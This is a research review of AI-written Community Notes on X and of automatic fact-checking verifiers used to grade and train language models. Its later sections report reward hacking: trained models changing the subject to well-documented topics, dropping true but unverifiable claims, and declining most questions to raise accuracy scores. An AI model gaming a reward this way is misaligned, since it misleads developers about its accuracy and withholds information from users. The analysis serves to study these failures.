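Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built an AI note writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. X supplied posts that enough users had flagged as potentially misleading. The writer used Grok-4-fast to search the web and X for evidence, then GPT-5-mini to decide whether to write a note. It wrote no note for 29% of the posts because people were unlikely to see them as misleading, and for 7% because it had too little evidence.

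The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and volunteers wrote 1,332 notes on 814 of the same posts. The comparison uses 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. The table shows the average share of each note's ratings that were "helpful".

| Raters | AI notes | Human notes | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% | 11.5 |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% | 12.8 |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% | 5.7 |

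All three groups preferred the AI notes on average, but right-leaning raters did so by a smaller margin. In a regression that allowed for differences between individual notes and raters, the AI's advantage on the scale from 0 to 1 was about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters and 0.01 among right-leaning ones. The AI often cited Reuters and the BBC, so distrust of mainstream outlets may be part of the reason, but Li and Bakker did not test this.

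The advantage was also small when the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post. The person gave both notes the same rating in 71% of these comparisons, rated the AI note higher in 15.8%, and rated the human note higher in 13.2%.

The AI's lead was largest on health and on conspiracy theories, subjects with plenty of authoritative sources. It had little or no lead on posts about AI-generated content, which also misled chatbots in Full Fact's trial.

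Despite the better ratings, X displayed a smaller share of the AI notes. Li and Bakker attribute this mainly to timing. Volunteers can write about a post immediately, but the AI had to wait for users to flag it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Human notes collected a median of 51 ratings and AI notes only 22, which lowered the AI notes' scores. The gap mostly vanishes in fairer comparisons:

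| Notes compared | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| At least 10 ratings | 18.7% | 20.9% |
| At least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| Written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |
| Written within half an hour of each other | 21.6% | 20.7% |

These figures fit the timing explanation, but they are not conclusive. Only 102 AI notes had a human note written within half an hour. Requiring many ratings may also favour successful notes, because people can keep rating a note after X displays it. The comparisons suggest that the AI notes were about as likely to succeed as human ones.

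In this experiment, users flagged the posts the AI could consider, and volunteers decided which notes everyone would see. The AI chose which flagged posts to address, what evidence to use and how to word the notes. The results therefore show that AI can write notes that people with different politics accept, once users have flagged suspicious posts.

### How AI came to write most displayed notes

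The share of displayed notes written by AI quickly rose to more than half. An early analysis in the Columbia Journalism Review found that eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes displayed each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of displayed notes, according to Indicator. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the team that runs Community Notes, reports that X's own Community Writer alone wrote 52% in June.

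R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers all the AI writers from September 2025 to March 2026. X displayed 18.0% of their notes and 8.9% of human notes, the reverse of Li and Bakker's result. The results probably differ mainly because Li and Bakker compared notes on the same posts, while R Street Institute included all volunteers' notes on any post. Its human total also includes notes saying that a post was not misleading, which make up about 18% of the total. If none of these counted as displayed, excluding them would raise the human rate to about 10.8%.

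AI seems to have replaced some successful human notes as well as adding new ones. Miller and colleagues report that the number of displayed notes rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived, and they describe the AI's work as adding to that of volunteers. Volunteers did keep proposing roughly as many notes as before, at least until March 2026. But if the Community Writer still wrote 52% of displayed notes in September, all other writers together produced 0.48 × 1.86 ≈ 0.89 times as many displayed notes as volunteers had a year earlier.

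X gives AI writers lists of posts that users have doubted, either by requesting a note or by asking Grok something like "is this true?" A question to Grok can lead to a note, although Bobek and colleagues found that few of the posts people asked about in early 2025 had notes. A single request or question is enough to put a post on the largest list, which had about 24,400 posts a day in June.

Even this list missed about 27% of the posts on which X displayed a volunteer's note. The Community Writer then narrows the list with a model that predicts which posts will end up with a displayed note. The model discards 83% of the list, including about a quarter of the posts that had a displayed volunteer's note. It avoids posts with few views because a note needs about ten ratings to be displayed.

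This model resembles the check-worthiness software some newsrooms use, but it learns from the past choices of note writers and raters rather than those of professional fact-checkers. If raters have seldom agreed about a subject, the model will treat new posts about it as unpromising. The training data also includes posts with successful AI notes, so the system's earlier choices can influence its later ones.

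AI writers can also earn a larger quota from X by avoiding subjects that divide raters. X scores each writer by subtracting its unhelpful notes from its helpful ones and dividing the result by the number of notes with enough ratings. A writer that scores 10% may publish 50 notes a day, and one that scores 20% may publish 500.

### How much notes depend on fact-checkers

Notes that cite fact-checks can also inherit the fact-checkers' choices. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) examined 664,000 English notes written before AI writers joined. At least 5% linked to a professional fact-check. The share was 7% among notes that raters found helpful and 1% among those they found unhelpful.

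Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar pattern in the United States, where X displayed 21.3% of the notes that cited a fact-check, compared with 15.2% of all notes. Citing a fact-check may have made these notes more convincing. But fact-checkers also prefer claims they can settle, and raters may find it easier to agree about those claims whatever source the note cites.

Borenstein and colleagues conclude that successful notes rely heavily on fact-checking. Their figures support a narrower conclusion, since 93% of the helpful notes cited no fact-checker. Some of those writers may have read a fact-check and linked only to its sources, so the true reliance could be greater. Reliance was strongest for complicated subjects. In a sample split equally between notes that cited a fact-check and notes that did not, posts that belonged to a wider narrative or conspiracy theory were about twice as likely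 to have a note that cited one.

AI writers seem to use fact-checks more than volunteers do. In Li and Bakker's data, 3.9% of AI notes cited Snopes, compared with 0.7% of human notes. Volunteers more often linked to other posts on X. The R Street Institute also lists Snopes, AFP Fact Check and PolitiFact among the sources that AI writers commonly cited. As AI writes more of the notes, gaps in fact-checkers' coverage could therefore affect Community Notes more.

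Other platforms are adopting similar schemes while fact-checkers are losing funding. TikTok and YouTube have versions of Community Notes. Meta offers notes in the United States, where it stopped paying fact-checkers, and is starting tests in 16 Latin American countries. Meta also requires agreement among contributors who usually disagree before it displays a note, according to its *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), a submission to its Oversight Board. If platforms replace more paid fact-checking with such schemes, note writers will have fewer fact-checks to cite.

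### Which party's posts get notes

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, tested whether fact-checkers' bias explains why Republicans receive harsher ratings. They used Community Notes because professional fact-checkers do not choose the posts or rate the notes. They studied 218,382 English-language notes that flagged a post as misleading, written between January 2023 and June 2024, and estimated each poster's party mainly from the accounts the person followed.

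Republicans had written the posts behind 60% of the proposed notes and 70% of the helpful ones. The helpful notes therefore concerned Republicans' posts 2.3 times as often as Democrats'. This ratio has two parts:

(60.05 ÷ 39.95) × (10.41% ÷ 6.78%) ≈ 1.50 × 1.54 ≈ 2.3

Contributors proposed 1.5 times as many notes on Republicans' posts as on Democrats', and each of those notes was about 1.5 times as likely to succeed. Contributors who target Republicans could explain the larger number of notes, but the higher success rate is harder to explain that way, because notes written only to attack an opponent should fail more often when both sides rate them.

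In a random sample of 474,394 posts, Democrats had written more than Republicans, so posting volume does not explain the party gap. The results are good evidence that the gap does not depend on the politics of professional fact-checkers, although notes can still cite fact-checkers' work.

Raters judge only the notes that someone has written, so they cannot correct for misleading posts by Democrats that nobody challenged. Community Notes therefore do not show that Republicans' posts are misleading 2.3 times as often as Democrats' posts. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also found more successful notes on right-leaning users' posts, but their comparison left out deleted posts, and they say left-leaning users may be more likely to delete a post after it receives a note.

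Their data also show that the partisan balance changes at each stage. These are the shares for US authors whose politics they could estimate:

| Posts | Left-leaning authors | Right-leaning authors |
|---|---|---|
| Users requested a note | 58% | 42% |
| Contributors proposed a note | 42% | 58% |
| X displayed a note | 31% | 69% |

Users requested notes on left-leaning authors' posts more often, but volunteers wrote more notes on right-leaning authors' posts. AI writers work from users' requests and questions, so their notes could have a different partisan balance from volunteers' notes even if both groups were equally accurate.

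### What ratings can and cannot correct

Raters from both sides can discourage slanted wording. In Li and Bakker's experiment, people with reservations about a note called it argumentative or biased in 15.4% of cases for AI notes and 22.3% for human notes. They also complained less often of speculation in the AI notes.

Ratings can improve the choice of sources too. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) cites research by Solovev and Pröllochs in which notes that linked to an outside source had 2.33 times the odds of being rated helpful, while links to highly biased sources on either side made notes seem less helpful. An AI writer that learns from these ratings could learn to avoid partisan sites. But raters can only compare evidence that someone has found. If both sides trust the same mistaken report, their agreement will not expose the error.

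Better wording may help AI notes on divisive subjects get displayed. The R Street Institute found that X displayed 15.8% of AI notes about politics and 5.7% of human ones. The AI writers may also have picked easier political posts, so wording may not explain the whole difference.

Raters can also report that a note was unnecessary. Those with reservations about an AI note did so 36.6% of the time, compared with 25.7% for human notes. The AI often took jokes, satire or opinions literally. R Street Institute found that every AI note it studied labelled the post misleading, and says that X gives AI writers no other option. However, X's developer documentation lists "not misleading" as a permitted label, so the designers of the AI writers may have chosen to use only "misleading".

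Ratings make no difference to a post that nobody has flagged or written a note about. Even when people flag a false local rumour, an AI writer may find no reliable source, and too few people may see the post for a note to get enough ratings. Language creates further gaps, and Indicator found that the languages and topics of AI notes reflect how operators set up their bots.

In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes to combine volunteers' knowledge with AI writing. When an experienced contributor flags a post, Grok drafts a note and revises it using volunteers' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter et al., 2026) examined 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts. Volunteers' suggestions generally made the notes more helpful, especially when the suggestions challenged a draft's main claim.

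Most Collaborative Notes concerned posts that had no other notes, so experienced contributors were filling some of the gaps in coverage. But the system rejected drafts that weren't in English, and X displayed Collaborative Notes less often than notes written by people alone or AI alone. De and colleagues identify a shortage of ratings as a major reason for the lower display rate.

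## Automatic fact-checkers that grade other models

Human raters are too expensive for most tests of a model's factual accuracy, so developers often use an AI verifier to grade the model instead. Some also use the grade as a reward in training, which makes the model more likely to write things the verifier can confirm. The verifier usually looks for evidence in Wikipedia or on the web, not in an archive of fact-checks.

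### From a text to a score

Most of these systems follow a method that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, tested on short biographies. They asked three AI systems to write about 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. They split each biography into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and looked for each one in the English Wikipedia. The score is

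supported claims ÷ all claims

so a biography with 24 supported claims out of 30 scores 80%. The average covers only the biographies a model agrees to write, so declining costs it nothing.

People graded the biographies at first, at a cost of about $4 each, and ChatGPT scored 58%. Min and colleagues then automated the grading. A program retrieved Wikipedia passages about the person, and a language model judged whether they supported each claim. For each system graded, the best version of the automated grader came within two percentage points of the human score.

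SAFE, introduced in 2024, replaced Wikipedia with web search. As *HalluLens* (2025) describes it, a language model splits the text into single facts and checks them using Google. The score also takes into account how many supported facts readers would want, so a model can't score well by writing one safe sentence. VeriScore, also introduced in 2024, leaves out unverifiable statements and checks the rest against web search results.

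### Two true biographies with different grades

In a hypothetical case, a model writes biographies of two scientists, each containing 20 true claims. The verifier finds evidence for 18 of the claims about the first scientist, who worked at a famous university, but for only 11 about the second, whose country has put few of its records online. The biographies score 90% and 55%, and a developer might wrongly conclude that the model made up nearly half of the second one.

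The scores differ because the method has only two labels, and a claim with no evidence gets the same label as a false one. Min and colleagues accurately define their score as support in a particular source, but anyone who reads it as a measure of truth must also assume that the source is complete.

Of 30 claims by the search-based system Perplexity that human graders had marked unsupported, 13 contradicted a specific sentence in Wikipedia. For another seven, graders had to read the whole page, and they often rejected the claim because the page did not mention it. One such claim was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charity, which could easily be true without appearing in his article.

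Like gaps in fact-checks, these gaps tend to affect obscure people and smaller languages. But fact-checks are missing because fact-checkers have chosen to examine other claims, while a biographical detail is missing when Wikipedia's volunteers have not written about it, or when newspapers, universities and governments have not put it online. Fact-checkers rarely investigate where a scientist studied, so publishing more fact-checks would do little to help check the second biography.

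Wikipedia has far more text in some languages than in others. *FactNet* (2026), a database that links facts to supporting text in Wikipedia, gets 63.4% of that text from five languages. In *Multi-FAct* (2024), Shafayat, Kim and colleagues compared Wikipedia articles about the same people in different languages. Although they chose people with unusually long Swahili articles, those articles averaged 866 words in translation, compared with 5,003 for the English versions.

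### What changed when graders searched more widely

The clearest evidence that thin sources lower grades comes from *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore* (Kim, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024). Native speakers graded biographies that GPT-4 had written in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali, covering 32 people per language. The graders first used one Wikipedia page in that language for each person, then the whole internet.

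| Language | Supported by one Wikipedia page | Supported by the internet | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 88.4% | 97.3% | 8.9 |
| Arabic | 81.9% | 90.5% | 8.6 |
| Bengali | 61.2% | 97.5% | 36.3 |

The Bengali biographies seemed far less accurate than the Spanish ones when graders checked them against one page, but the two were practically equal when graders could use the internet. The text and the graders' language skills had not changed, so nearly all of the 27-point gap came from the evidence available to them. The samples are small and the model is old, but a newer model would have the same problem if a developer graded it against the same pages.

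Google searches improved automatic grading too. When Gemini Pro used a Wikipedia page to grade GPT-4's Bengali claims, it wrongly rejected 44.7% of them. With Google searches, this fell to 10.9%, while wrong acceptances rose only from 0.2% to 1.3%. The trade-off was worse in Arabic, where wrong rejections fell from 20.1% to 8.8% but wrong acceptances rose from 1.6% to 6.0%.

Kim and colleagues also tried adding background information that GPT-4 wrote from memory. This worked slightly better than Google in Spanish and much worse in Bengali. It also meant that some of the evidence used to check GPT-4's biographies came from GPT-4 itself.

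Shafayat and colleagues found that grading errors grew as the reference article got shorter. Merging the articles from all the non-English Wikipedias they studied brought the average error close to zero. They note that merging does not help people who have only a short article in one language, which may be true of many local politicians.

Giving an automatic fact-checker more pages can also make its grading worse. For *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and two smaller models write texts on 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. They graded the English texts against each subject's Wikipedia page, then graded them again with added pages from a Wikipedia search. With the added pages, GPT-5's score for the least-viewed rivers rose from 0.50 to 0.53, but its score for the most-viewed ones fell from 0.74 to 0.66. In Chinese, its overall score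 for rivers fell from 0.38 to 0.20. Extra pages cannot make a supported claim unsupported, so the fact-checker must have handled the evidence badly. It passed only five paragraphs to the grading model, and irrelevant paragraphs probably displaced useful ones.

Models also make more real mistakes about obscure subjects. Braslavski and colleagues checked the river lengths in GPT-5's answers against a database. The typical error was 51 km for the most-viewed rivers and 99 km for the least-viewed, even though those rivers are generally shorter. A low grade on an obscure subject can therefore reflect both real errors and missing evidence.

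A subject's location mattered less than its popularity in these tests. GPT-5's English texts scored 0.55 for African rivers and 0.45 for European ones, with no consistent pattern across subjects. In Shafayat and colleagues' study, GPT-4's English biographies of national leaders scored from 0.61 to 0.63, depending on the continent. But presidents and prime ministers have substantial articles almost everywhere, and Braslavski and colleagues excluded subjects with very short articles. Both studies therefore left out many of the subjects most likely to get an unfair grade.

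### Using the score as a reward

During training, a developer can have a model write several answers to a question, grade them automatically, and adjust the model to make the higher-scoring answers more likely. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) did this at Meta, using VeriScore to grade the answers. They cut the time to check an answer from about two minutes to less than five seconds, which made grading practical during training.

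When they rewarded only the supported share, the model learned to write much shorter answers with less detail. They therefore used a reward with three parts:

reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

F is the number of supported claims, T is the total number of claims, and λ and μ set the weight of detail and relevance. Across six tests, the average share of supported claims rose by 23.1 percentage points, and the answers contained 23% more supported claims.

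The two invented biographies show what else a model might learn from such a reward. The table gives the first part of the reward for three ways of answering.

| Answer | First scientist | Second scientist |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 true claims | 18 ÷ 21 = 0.86 | 11 ÷ 21 = 0.52 |
| Only the claims with findable evidence | 18 ÷ 19 = 0.95 | 11 ÷ 12 = 0.92 |
| Two findable claims about the scientist and 18 about a well-documented subject | 20 ÷ 21 = 0.95 | 20 ÷ 21 = 0.95 |

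Because this kind of training compares answers to the same question, differences between their scores would discourage the model from writing about the second scientist, but low scores for every answer would not do so on their own. Leaving out true claims that the verifier cannot confirm raises the score by 0.09 for the first scientist and 0.39 for the second. Changing the subject raises it by slightly more than 0.09 for the first and by more than 0.39 for the second.

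The other parts of the reward are meant to prevent this, but they may be too weak. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the settings released with the method give detail no extra weight and relevance a weight of 0.1. If the full answer earned the relevance bonus and the change of subject did not, the full answer would win by 0.96 to 0.95 for the first scientist but lose by 0.62 to 0.95 for the second.

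Other developers avoid searching during training. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward based on facts that the original model already knew and that the developers had verified. This removes the cost of searching, but it could favour subjects the model knew well.

### What the trained models did

In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues saw a model change the subject when asked who Leon Wildes was. It said that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

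Amatya and colleagues found more cases when they retrained a small Llama model with the same method. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model responded that it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. That answer scored 0.93 on the first part of the reward. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the model gave a short, vague answer and switched to the much more famous soprano Kiri Te Kanawa.

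These answers show that a model can earn reward by changing the subject, but they don't show that training made the habit more common. The researchers' figures imply that the model wrote about 1.4 supported but irrelevant claims per biography before training and 1.1 after. Their training run was only about a tenth as long as the original, so a longer one might have had a stronger effect.

The researchers also tested four other training methods, and none substantially improved on the untrained model in a common test. The choice of evidence affected which methods seemed to work. When the researchers checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search, the untrained model's score fell from 0.35 to 0.14. Two trained models that had scored slightly below it now scored above it, one by a statistically significant margin.

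By contrast, *FactAlign* (2024), which presents one of the four methods, reports that replacing Google with a Wikipedia search barely affected the method's grades. The test used English questions on 38 broad topics, and the method could search beyond a single article, so Wikipedia probably covered more of the answers.

No study here measures whether training on these scores makes a model say less about poorly documented people, places or languages. Amatya and colleagues used only English data and did not compare regions. Their biography prompts came from the FActScore collection, which covers a range of nationalities and levels of fame, so researchers could start with the existing answers. They would need to count the true and relevant claims about each group before and after training, and have people search widely enough to confirm the obscure ones.

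### Rewarding a model for declining

Developers can also reward a model for admitting that it does not know. KnowRL, another method that Amatya and colleagues tested, gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If the chance of being right is p, the expected reward for answering is

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

This exceeds 1 only if p is above two thirds, so a model that is less sure than that does better to decline.

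KnowRL compares answers with known correct ones, so missing evidence does not affect this part of its reward. Missing evidence would affect the reward if a developer used the same scoring with a search-based verifier. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions about each of the two invented scientists correctly, and the verifier can confirm 90% of the correct answers about the first and 55% about the second. The model would then get credit for 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of its answers about the first and 0.8 × 0.55 = 44% of those about the second. It would learn to answer questions about the first scientist and decline those about the second, although it knows both equally well.

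KnowRL's reported accuracy counts only the questions a model answers. On 500 difficult questions, the published KnowRL model declined 93.0% of the time, compared with 10.2% for the model it was built from. Accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, even though the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. Still, declining was usually better than giving another wrong answer.

### Counting missing evidence separately

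A grading program could add a third label for insufficient evidence, which many other AI verifiers already use. The first invented biography would then be 90% supported and 10% without evidence, and the second would be 55% supported and 45% without evidence. A developer could see that the verifier had found no false claims in either.

Amatya and colleagues had human graders check 300 of VeriScore's verdicts and similarly let them answer "cannot tell" if the search results did not settle a claim. Where two graders agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. It had rejected the other 35% even though its search results supported them. The researchers counted "cannot tell" as agreement with a rejection, so more than 35% of the rejected claims could be true.

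A third label would also change what a training reward encourages. If a claim earned 1 point when supported, −1 when contradicted and 0 when the verifier found nothing, the model would have no incentive to leave out true claims about the second scientist that the verifier could not confirm. But it would also face no penalty for inventing details too obscure to check, and it could still earn points by changing the subject. The reward would need a strong relevance requirement and perhaps a small penalty for unconfirmed claims, though that penalty would bring back some of the disadvantage for poorly documented people. None of these training studies reports testing such a reward.
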